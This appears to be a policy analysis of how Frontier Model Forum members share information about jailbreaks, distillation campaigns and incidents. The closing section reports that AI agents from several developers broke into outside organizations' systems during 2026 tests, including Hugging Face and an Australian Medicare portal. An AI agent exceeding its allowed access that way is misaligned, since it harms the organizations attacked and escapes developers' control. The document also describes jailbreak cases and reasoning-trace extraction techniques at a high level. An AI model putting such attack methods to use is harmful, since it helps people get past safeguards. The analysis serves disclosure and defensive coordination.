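The Frontier Model Forum calls the scope "deliberately narrow." It argues that well-defined categories let it bring together the people who can fix a problem and give them the information they need. A vague mandate, it says, encourages over-sharing and lets important reports miss the people who need them, because nobody is responsible for receiving them. Meserole likewise told Congress that sharing channels should prioritize useful information over volume.

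Federal audits of cyber threat sharing support part of this, because they found that participants struggled to pick out the information relevant to their own sector. A biosecurity team at an AI company would probably stop opening alerts if most of them concerned stolen credit cards. A narrow scope should also reduce antitrust risk, since the companies would have fewer occasions to discuss their businesses.

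But the federal program's reports lacked context, in addition to covering too much, and a narrow category doesn't make a report more complete. Six companies are also less likely to produce too many reports than a system open to any firm that signs up, so the FMF's argument will become stronger if it admits many more members. For now, the narrow scope probably does more to reassure lawyers and keep the right engineers involved than to limit the number of reports.

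The companies may also have drawn the categories around dangers they already recognize. The vulnerabilities category could cover many unforeseen problems, since almost any serious fault affects a model's "intended functionality". But the capabilities category covers only large-scale harm, so a model that was very good at defrauding individual pensioners might not qualify until the total losses were enormous. The FMF says it aims to refine its sharing over time, but has not said who can propose a new category or how members would approve one.

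The more serious objection is that outsiders can't assess a voluntary agreement they can't read. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (November 2025), Nicholas Felstead, a legal scholar who supports cooperation on safety, notes the shortage of public information about how FMF members share. He calls the FMF's work laudable but argues that direct agreements between companies can go deeper and include binding commitments. The FMF has since met part of the complaint by publishing its covered uses, which are the things recipients may do with the information, but it hasn't said what happens if they do something else.

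The FMF's published material does not show how strict the agreement is. Members could be required to report grave flaws within days, with an auditor checking how recipients use the reports and violators losing their membership. The material is also consistent with an agreement that lets members choose what to share and when, with no checks. The emphasis on voluntary sharing suggests the looser arrangement, but customers and legislators cannot be sure.

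Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Amazon at 75% on whether it shares information with industry peers and government bodies. The passages it quotes to support the score state principles or intentions, and none reports an actual exchange. Amazon may share a great deal, but a score based on its published policy can't show that.

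A defender of the Frontier Model Forum could reply that results matter more than contract terms. The Forum reports concrete safety and security improvements at member firms in the first year. Companies that deal with one another every week may share readily without penalties. Their lawyers might also have refused to sign anything stricter, so loose terms may have been necessary to get all six companies to sign.

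That would justify loose terms, but not keeping them secret. FS-ISAC publishes its rules while keeping its members' alerts private, and the FMF could likewise publish its agreement without revealing any jailbreaks. Some clauses might describe security procedures that an attacker could exploit, or help someone suing a member, but the FMF could redact those and release the rest. None of its three public documents on the agreement explains why it has not.

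## What the member firms are known to have shared

Judging the agreements by their results rather than their contract terms means looking at what the six companies have told one another. The table lists the exchanges with the best public evidence and who vouches for each.

| What companies passed on | When | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from jailbreaks that Anthropic published | Before the March 2025 agreement | The FMF alone |
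| Lessons from OpenAI's threat intelligence reports | Before the March 2025 agreement | The FMF alone |
| Security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and safety protocols | First year of the agreement | The FMF alone |
| Material behind the FMF's resources on dual-use prompts | First year of the agreement | The FMF alone |
| Signs of adversarial distillation | By April 2026 | OpenAI for its own part; unnamed sources for Google and Anthropic |
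| A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, from Amazon to Anthropic | June 2026 | Press reports that rest partly on unnamed sources |

Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment on the distillation exchange, according to Hindustan Times. Most of the other entries rely on the FMF's own statements. The FMF is not independent of its member firms, which fund it, but any of the six could object to a false account of its own conduct. Its statements are therefore probably accurate, but they are very general.

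### Warnings before the agreement

Before its members signed an agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) tried out what it called "preliminary briefings of key lessons from member firm publications". It gave two examples in its March 2025 announcement. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, and OpenAI had published reports on people who misused its models. In both cases, the FMF helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other firms.

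The FMF's phrase "responsible notification" leaves unclear whether those researchers heard before the public did. In computer security the phrase usually means an early warning, but a briefing on lessons from a publication could also come afterwards. The timing matters a great deal for a jailbreak. A rival that hears on Friday about a paper due on Monday has a weekend to test its own model and add a filter. If it hears on Tuesday, the paper is already public, and the briefing is useful only for what its engineers can learn by questioning the people who found the flaw.

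Giving other developers a threat report a few days before publication may be too late to help them. *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's grading of AI companies, lists OpenAI's threat reports and the tactics they cover, such as phishing, malware development and election interference. The four most recent reports listed are from October 2024 and February, June and October 2025. If OpenAI banned a group of attackers the day after one report, a rival that relied on the next would wait about four months to read about them. The group could open accounts with that rival on the day of the ban, so a notice would have to go out around then to help.

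### The first year under the agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gave the fullest account of the exchange in its *Progress Update* of February 2026, which is about a page long. The FMF listed the agreement's three categories (vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern) and wrote that member firms "have successfully shared the covered information above". Taken literally, that means there has been at least one exchange in each category.

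Its examples are narrower: security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and enhanced safety protocols. None of these is clearly a report on an attacker or a warning about what a new model can do. Developers have the most commercial reason to withhold capability warnings, so it would be useful to know whether the companies exchange them regularly. The FMF's sentence doesn't show this, because it would be true even if one company had shared such a warning only once.

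The repositories are the most promising item. A jailbreak repository is presumably a collection of prompts that have defeated some model's safeguards. A recipient could run the collection against its own model overnight, see which prompts work, and train a filter on those. Free-riding is less of a worry because the collection adds to a rival's own security work instead of replacing it. How much it helps depends on whether the prompts are new. If the sender blocked them a year ago and people have since posted them on social media, the recipient probably has them already. The FMF has not said how old the shared prompts were.

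Safety protocols are slightly out of place here, because they are defenses and all three categories describe dangers. Companies may send a fix along with the flaw it addresses. If so, they are sharing more than the categories suggest, since a working fix can save a rival weeks of effort.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) made stronger claims about results between February and May 2026. In February it wrote that the information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve their models and systems. In its May brief, it credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms." It didn't identify a specific improvement, company or model in either statement. A developer could easily give an example in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Without revealing the prompts or who sent them, it could say that it had added 300 prompts from other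 developers to its tests and that 40 of them had worked before it retrained the model.

Meserole's testimony to the House subcommittee in June gave no more detail about what firms had shared. He said that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, but he gave no comparable figure for the exchange. He said that the FMF had established it, described its purpose and referred the subcommittee to the February update. He was asking Congress to support existing channels, so evidence that the FMF's channel was heavily used would have helped his case, but he may not have had the companies' permission to share it.

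### Resources for dual-use prompts

A dual-use prompt is a request that could serve a legitimate or a harmful end. A toxicologist and a poisoner might both ask how a nerve agent disables an enzyme, and an administrator and an intruder might both ask for a script that finds weak points in a network. Answering every such request would help the poisoner, but refusing them all would also deny help to the toxicologist. Each developer decides for itself which requests to refuse, and a user refused by one company's model can try another's.

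In February the FMF said it had used the agreement to develop resources on such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, including "emerging practice documents for model outputs" and related evaluation datasets. The documents presumably advise developers on what a model should include in an answer or leave out, and the datasets are presumably sets of test prompts that show what a given model includes and omits. These resources are the clearest known case of the companies using what they share to make something together, instead of just forwarding warnings.

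The FMF said it aimed to share more about these resources "later this year". On September 10, 2026, its *Publications* page did not list them. The closest title, a July brief on testing models for weapons and cyber risks in several languages, covers a different subject. In November the FMF released a scale for rating jailbreaks, but that isn't the promised material either.

The resources may still exist. The FMF promised to share more about them but did not promise to publish them, and it plans to distribute some tools that it considers too sensitive to release publicly. Keeping test prompts private makes sense because a developer could train its model to pass a public test without making it safer overall. General guidance on how to answer a toxicologist seems much less dangerous to publish, and companies outside the FMF would learn the most from it.

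### Companies outside the Forum

The FMF said in February that it planned to expand the exchange to other frontier developers, and in May it was still "working to expand" it. Its September list included no announcement of a pilot, and the newest item under its news heading was the February update. The FMF could have begun a pilot without announcing it.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is one developer the pilot could include. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager, tried to warn the company in October 2025. He had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and had used it to get step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He wrote to the company's safety address, enclosed redacted evidence, and received an automated reply. This is his own account,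 and the company may have acted without telling him.

Membership would at least give such a company named counterparts at six others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that they often needed personal contacts to get a developer's attention at all. But the same story could make existing members hesitate, because they would be giving working jailbreaks to a company that might not read them, guard them well, or have much to send back. The FMF could start a newcomer on less dangerous material, such as attackers' addresses, and add jailbreaks later.

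### Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5

The warning between members with the best-documented timing may not have gone through the FMF. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that gave users access to information they could use in a cyberattack, and that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". The account implies that they found it after the launch. If so, Anthropic heard within about two days, because by June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was discussing the flaw with White House officials and the Treasury secretary.

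The press accounts of Jassy's conversations rely on unnamed sources, but the government's next action is public. The Straits Times reported in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* that on June 12 the government directed Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and that Anthropic responded by disabling both worldwide. Anthropic later restored Fable 5.

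Amazon could have reached Anthropic without the agreement. It is a major investor in the company, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) points out, and its researchers could have called someone they knew there. The case therefore shows that one member can warn another quickly, but not that the agreement made any difference.

The agreement's limits on use probably wouldn't have stopped Amazon from telling the government, because they bind companies that receive information and Amazon had found this flaw itself. The answer would be less clear if Anthropic had found the flaw first and reported it to Amazon in confidence. None of the nine covered uses mentions passing a report to officials, but the FMF has not published its rule on this. After June, any member about to report a serious flaw in its own model has reason to ask whether a recipient could pass the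 report to the White House. If the answer is unclear, the member's lawyers may tell it not to report the flaw until it has a fix.

The government has an interest in hearing about a dangerous flaw in a model that anyone can use. The companies and officials disagreed over how dangerous this one was, and they had no agreed scale that could have settled the matter. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it was a narrow bypass rather than a full jailbreak.

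In July, Anthropic proposed a scale for scoring cyber jailbreaks. It developed the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, its program for giving defenders access to advanced cyber capabilities, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. In November, the FMF released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores nearly the same four things from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents strikingly similar but says that Anthropic's involvement in writing the second could not be confirmed.

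The resemblance is probably the most visible sign of members sharing one firm's work, though this happened largely in public. The FMF framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, and the FMF advises against relying on it yet. The FMF is taking comments until December 21, 2026, according to Kumari in *Explained*. If the members adopt the framework, a security team that receives 20 jailbreaks will know which to test first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that each company currently grades jailbreaks by its own rules, so a jailbreak that one treats as an emergency may be a low priority for another.

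### What independent assessors record

The "Industry information sharing" entry in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 document cites the FMF agreement and names companies that signed it. Neither a signature nor Amazon's score for its published policy shows how much a company shares.

The institute's grades for risk assessment are more relevant to information sharing. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind received a C+ in that category, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The index covered how each company handles responsible disclosure and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. But a company could run a generous bounty program and tell its rivals nothing about what it learned. We also can't infer from Meta's low grade whether it contributes to the FMF exchange.

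### Figures the FMF could publish

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to use the FMF channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in more disclosure, but the request is modest. The FMF's public accounts do not give the number of reports, the speed at which companies send them, a breakdown by company, or the number rejected or held back.

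The usual reason for secrecy in this field is that details can help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page explains that experts review all such material for information hazards before publication. That is a sound reason to withhold a working prompt, but knowing that six companies exchanged 80 of them would not help an attacker.

A yearly total for each of the three categories would be the easiest figure to release. The Treasury's inspector general published a similar count of the department's written products for banks. The FMF would have to define what it counts, because a repository with 20 techniques and 500 rewordings of each could count as 20 items or 10,000. A large total can be very misleading, as it was in the federal indicator program. Quarterly figures would be riskier than annual ones, because a spring figure showing a single capability warning just before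 one member launched a model would point to that member.

The new rating scale would make the totals more informative, since ten critical jailbreaks matter more than a thousand trivial ones. But ratings from different years would not be directly comparable. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before any other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that enabled a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A fall in critical ratings could therefore mean that safeguards had improved, or only that attackers' other tools had improved.

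Speed depends on how long a company takes to notify the others after discovering a flaw, and how long a recipient then takes to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a time to fix published for every model. That would help customers, but it would also help attackers find the slowest company. The FMF could instead publish one figure for all six companies, provided it also reported the worst case, which a median can hide. If companies shared nine flaws within two days and a tenth after 200 days, the median would still be at most two days.

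Figures for each company are more sensitive. A developer that reported 50 flaws in its own models might look less safe than one that reported none, and people suing it could use the record. Even so, the Homeland Security inspector general disclosed how much the largest participant in the federal program supplied, but did not name the participant. The FMF could say how many of its six members contributed during the year and what share came from the largest contributor. This would show whether one or two companies supply most of the information, though customers wouldn't know which companies to reward.

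The most informative number would be the proportion of shared jailbreaks that worked on a recipient's model and were new to the recipient. If it were 40% rather than 2%, the companies would be helping one another fix many vulnerabilities they had missed, instead of mostly sharing what the others already knew. Recipients could report this number to the FMF in confidence, and the FMF could publish the average.

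Reports that never enter the exchange are the hardest to count. Some come from outside researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons, but they require the finders to sign non-disclosure agreements. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on Google's model may not be free to tell Google, Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn, so Google may depend on OpenAI or Anthropic to pass it on. (Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 does let researchers tell other developers.)

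The FMF can count the reports its own staff reject, but only the companies know what they decided not to send. The companies could record each finding that their engineers wanted to share and their lawyers blocked, along with the reason. Meserole has asked the government for clearer antitrust guidance, and these records would show how often the current uncertainty prevents sharing.

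## Sharing signs of model copying: the 2026 exchange on distillation

The six companies say little about most of what they exchange, but three of them have publicly complained that competitors copy their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends questions or tasks to a strong AI model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to imitate its answers. The student can gain skills that would have cost far more to develop from scratch.

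Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Many also train on output from other companies' models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that training on output from any model you don't own is arguably distillation. Beren (2026) acknowledges in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that his company, Zyphra, does this too, because models are much cheaper to consult than human experts.

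The companies object to adversarial distillation, which a competitor carries out at scale and against the teacher model's terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times. Such terms are years old, and Lambert writes that nobody has acted against the smaller developers who broke them. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. A Chinese intellectual property specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) thinks US companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law defines distillation clearly. In practice, distillation is called adversarial because it involves a breach of contract and usually some deceit, such as fraudulent accounts.

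### Three disclosures in February 2026

Google and OpenAI made their complaints on February 12. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's main family of models. The attackers wanted its reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model produces before it answers. A trace is better training material than an answer alone because a model trained on it can learn to imitate the method, so Google normally shows users only a summary. The attackers told Gemini to write its thinking in the user's language, apparently to get the full text and to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the traces. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world and didn't blame China for the copying.

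In a memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on US companies' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defenses, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025.

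Anthropic gave the most detail, on February 23. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts.

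Anthropic says it identified the three companies from network addresses, request metadata, and in some cases confirmation from "industry partners" that had seen the same actors. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer behavior. But Anthropic holds the underlying records, so outsiders have to take most of the attribution on trust.

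### Why one company sees only part of a campaign

The February totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach in ordinary use. The average also hides large differences between campaigns. Anthropic published more figures in September, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives enough of them to compare.

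| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |
| Moonshot, ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |

A limit on heavy use might catch an Alibaba account, but it would miss Moonshot's, which made fewer than six requests a day. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded questions from customers of its own Kimi models to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. Because the questions came from real people, their content wouldn't have looked odd either.

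Links between accounts reveal such a campaign. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. In the Alibaba case, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), every account sent the same fixed instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning, which let Anthropic treat them all as one operation.

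A distiller that spreads its accounts across Claude, GPT and Gemini leaves each developer with fewer connections to find. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that Chinese companies do this deliberately so that no single provider will detect their work. If Anthropic shared the fixed instruction from the Alibaba campaign, OpenAI could search its own records for it and might find accounts that had shown too little activity to be noticed.

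Anthropic wouldn't have to hand over its customers' conversations to do this. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. By comparing hashes, two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. This works for a prompt reused word for word, but changing one word produces a different hash. Sharing raw text would catch more variants but would give less privacy. Anthropic says some of the exchanges it saw contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies.

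Network addresses are also less useful here than in banking. One proxy network described by Anthropic ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so a developer that blocked all the network's addresses would cut off those customers too. The network also replaces banned accounts with new ones, so a description of the prompts may stay useful for longer than a list of accounts.

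Some copying leaves no suspicious accounts to report. A developer can buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct attacks. The original users may be ordinary customers, and their accounts would not show where the text went later.

### The April exchange and the claim that nobody was collaborating

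On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to detect adversarial distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google and Anthropic declined to comment.

But Anthropic had already gone further in its February post, writing that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It didn't name the recipients or mention the FMF, so this may have been a separate arrangement, but the post is Anthropic's own statement that it shares such information with competitors.

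Bloomberg's sources said the exchange was limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share, according to the full story in Hindustan Times. The story didn't name Amazon, Microsoft or Meta as participants. Amazon and Microsoft would be useful participants because both sell other developers' models through their cloud services, and Anthropic says the proxy networks send traffic through third-party clouds as well as Anthropic's own systems.

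Just Security's article, published after a bill on the subject reached Congress on July 23, appears to contradict all this. It states flatly that US companies "are not collaborating with each other to stop this adversarial extraction". But it later acknowledges that the FMF has facilitated some information sharing among its members, and it quotes Meserole as saying that they had discussed identifying distillation but not countering it.

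The accounts are compatible if "collaborating to stop" means acting jointly. Under the arrangement Bloomberg described, OpenAI could tell Anthropic that a certain pattern of prompts is a sign of distillation. Anthropic would then decide by itself whether to ban the customer accounts showing that pattern, slow them down or keep watching them. The two companies apparently don't plan a joint response, such as refusing the same reseller or requiring the same proof of identity from new customers.

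The article discusses offering a new model only to trusted partners for its first months. This would delay copying, but it would need much more coordination. If one company held back and another sold a similar model to everyone, distillers would use the second model. Developers would all have to hold back together, and an agreement among competitors to restrict sales is much riskier under antitrust law than a warning about fraudulent accounts.

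The article's opening claim is therefore too broad. It was written by people who developed a legislative proposal on this topic and gave input on the July bill, so they had a reason to emphasize the gap such legislation would fill. Bloomberg's sources wanted clearer guidance from the government and may have had a similar reason for calling the exchange limited. The companies may also have shared less in July than in April, but nothing public suggests it.

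The September advisory gives some support to the pessimistic view. The agencies urged US companies to "establish" intelligence sharing across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models. The word "establish" suggests that officials didn't think an adequate exchange already existed. They also listed Grok among the copied models. Its developer, SpaceXAI, is outside the FMF, so the six members can't count on getting its information.

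### Copying after the exchange began

Sharing information did not stop large-scale copying. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, on top of the 151 million it attributed to Alibaba. It counted more than 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February disclosure. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, possibly with rivals' help.

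Anthropic later said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anthropic often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. The safeguards include new classifiers, which are programs that recognize suspicious requests. Rivals' information could have helped to train these classifiers, but Anthropic hasn't claimed that it did.

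Its success may have moved the problem to a competitor. Unnamed sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's defenses were looser. Nobody has published technical evidence for this, but on September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users, in a campaign going back to July, and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

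If distillers move to another company's models when one company blocks them, the best time to warn the others is before the block takes effect. Anthropic could have told OpenAI when it planned to switch on its classifiers and what kinds of prompts to expect. Neither company has said whether this happened.

### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

US officials think distillation is the main reason Chinese developers have kept up. The agencies' advisory calls it the core of those developers' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When the April exchange became public, the three US companies had offered no evidence of how much Chinese progress depended on copying.

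The best independent evidence that the practice is common comes from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 in a similar way in April 2025. These scientists published their methods, so they evidently didn't see them as theft. The documents show that people distill, but not how much their models improve as a result.

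Lambert estimated from the February figures that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He concluded that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. DeepSeek's July volume makes his conclusion about DeepSeek look dated, although a large number of exchanges may not yield much useful training data.

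Even large amounts of copied text help mainly with fine-tuning, the stage of training that gives the student model a reasonable starting point. The larger gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when a checker confirms its solution. Another model's answers can't replace these attempts, so the student has to produce them itself, which takes a great deal of computing power. Beren and Lambert both make this argument, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. He thinks it still helps most when a developer enters a field where US models are far ahead.

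Lambert also disputes the advisory's claim that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. He thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. It launched on June 9, US export controls then applied to it for 18 days, and by late July US officials were already accusing Moonshot of using it for K3. A few weeks might be enough to add some examples at the end of training, but they leave little time for Fable 5 to have shaped the model.

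The advisory has another problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, and they may hold intelligence they can't publish, but the error makes it harder to rely on their account of which models were used to train which.

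Strong performance by a Chinese model does not show how much of the work behind it was original, because a distilled model can outperform the model it was distilled from. In April, the White House claimed that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this no longer held consistently, and pointed to the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. But Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model also once overtook its larger Opus, partly, in Lambert's view, because Anthropic had distilled it so well.

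Losing access to US models would be a better test. Kevin Xu, who visited Chinese laboratories, predicts in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that it would be a temporary setback, worse for independent developers than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Anthropic's new defenses could have provided such a test, but if the distillers moved to OpenAI, they still had access to US models.

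### Safety and revenue

Developers argue that distillation is dangerous because it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters that check prompts and replies, run on the developer's servers, so distillation doesn't copy them. The teacher's training to refuse harmful requests may not carry over either, since a distiller has little reason to collect refusals. Meserole told Congress that state-linked hackers could use the resulting models against the United States. If a developer releases the student model for anyone to download, criminals can use it too, with no company watching for misuse.

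However, most of this applies to any powerful model that people can download. Its users can cheaply train away its refusals whether its developer copied Claude or started from nothing. The risk distillation adds is that Chinese developers catch up faster, so the safety case is only as strong as the evidence for that speedup. Meserole testified that distillation had helped shrink the US lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that the gap in cyber abilities between downloadable models and those that companies keep on their own servers had narrowed, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But that measurement doesn't separate distillation from the other ways of catching up.

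The companies also have money at stake. US officials have estimated that unauthorized distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Google called the practice intellectual property theft, which Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes as a somewhat loaded position. Google also wrote that these attacks don't usually put average users at risk and mainly threaten model developers and service providers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April memo that copies could undercut US products on price and that their makers could strip out security protocols, ASIS International reports.

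Critics think calling distillation an attack obscures how ordinary much of it is. In *The Distillation Panic*, a May essay summarized by bayesiansapien (2026), Lambert objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it lumps a standard training method together with jailbreaking and false identities. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai treats the White House memo as a defense of American competitive interests. When US officials raised the subject at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials also defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against outright theft but made no concrete commitments.

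Anthropic and OpenAI can sincerely fear both lost sales and dangerous copies, and the commercial motive makes them more willing to share signs of copying. Unlike the firms in Gordon and colleagues' model, each is harmed when its rival is attacked, because a cheap model trained on Claude takes customers from OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Each company therefore protects some of its own revenue by helping the other catch distillers. A company lacks that commercial reason to warn a rival that its own unreleased model is unusually good at biology, so the distillation exchange is weak evidence that the companies would share such a warning.

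The overlap of motives also makes it unclear how much copying the FMF agreement covers, given its focus on national security and public safety. Copying a model's hacking skills clearly falls within that focus. But according to the September advisory, Alibaba also used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its models' customer service dialogue. That may reduce US companies' sales but hardly endangers the public, and the FMF hasn't said whether members may use the agreement to report it.

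## The 2026 AI agent break-ins and how word of them reached others

In 2026, several developers' AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organizations' computers during tests. This was worse news for the developers to share than distillation, which is someone else's misconduct.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Starting in April, Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organizations, and Anthropic later found a fourth case from January. Meta disclosed in August that its model had compromised an outside organization, and Google confirmed a similar case from a test in May. On June 18, an agent reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

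The table counts each delay from the first day of the break-in, and gives a range where only the month is public.

| Case | Break-in | How word got out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by its own account | July 11–13 | July 16, to the public | 5 days |
| Hugging Face, from OpenAI | July 11–13 | July 20, to Hugging Face | 9 days |
| | | July 21, to the public | 10 days |
| Anthropic's three organizations | From April | July 27, to the organizations | 88–117 days for the earliest |
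| | | July 30, to the public | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | September, to the public | At least 7 months |
| Meta | Before August | August 5, to the public | Unclear |
| Google | May | About September 19, to the public | 111–141 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | September 10, to the Australian government | 84 days |

By OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts, almost all of their delay came from not noticing the problem, rather than from waiting to report it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company identified its three cases on July 24 and sent notices three days later. The same may not be true of Google or the Medicare case, because those dates don't separate the time it took to discover the problem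 from the time it took to tell anyone.

The organizations that the agents attacked did not always notice either. Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days, but the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected anything.

### Two companies investigating one attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous AI system. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

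OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about the company's test servers on July 19. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

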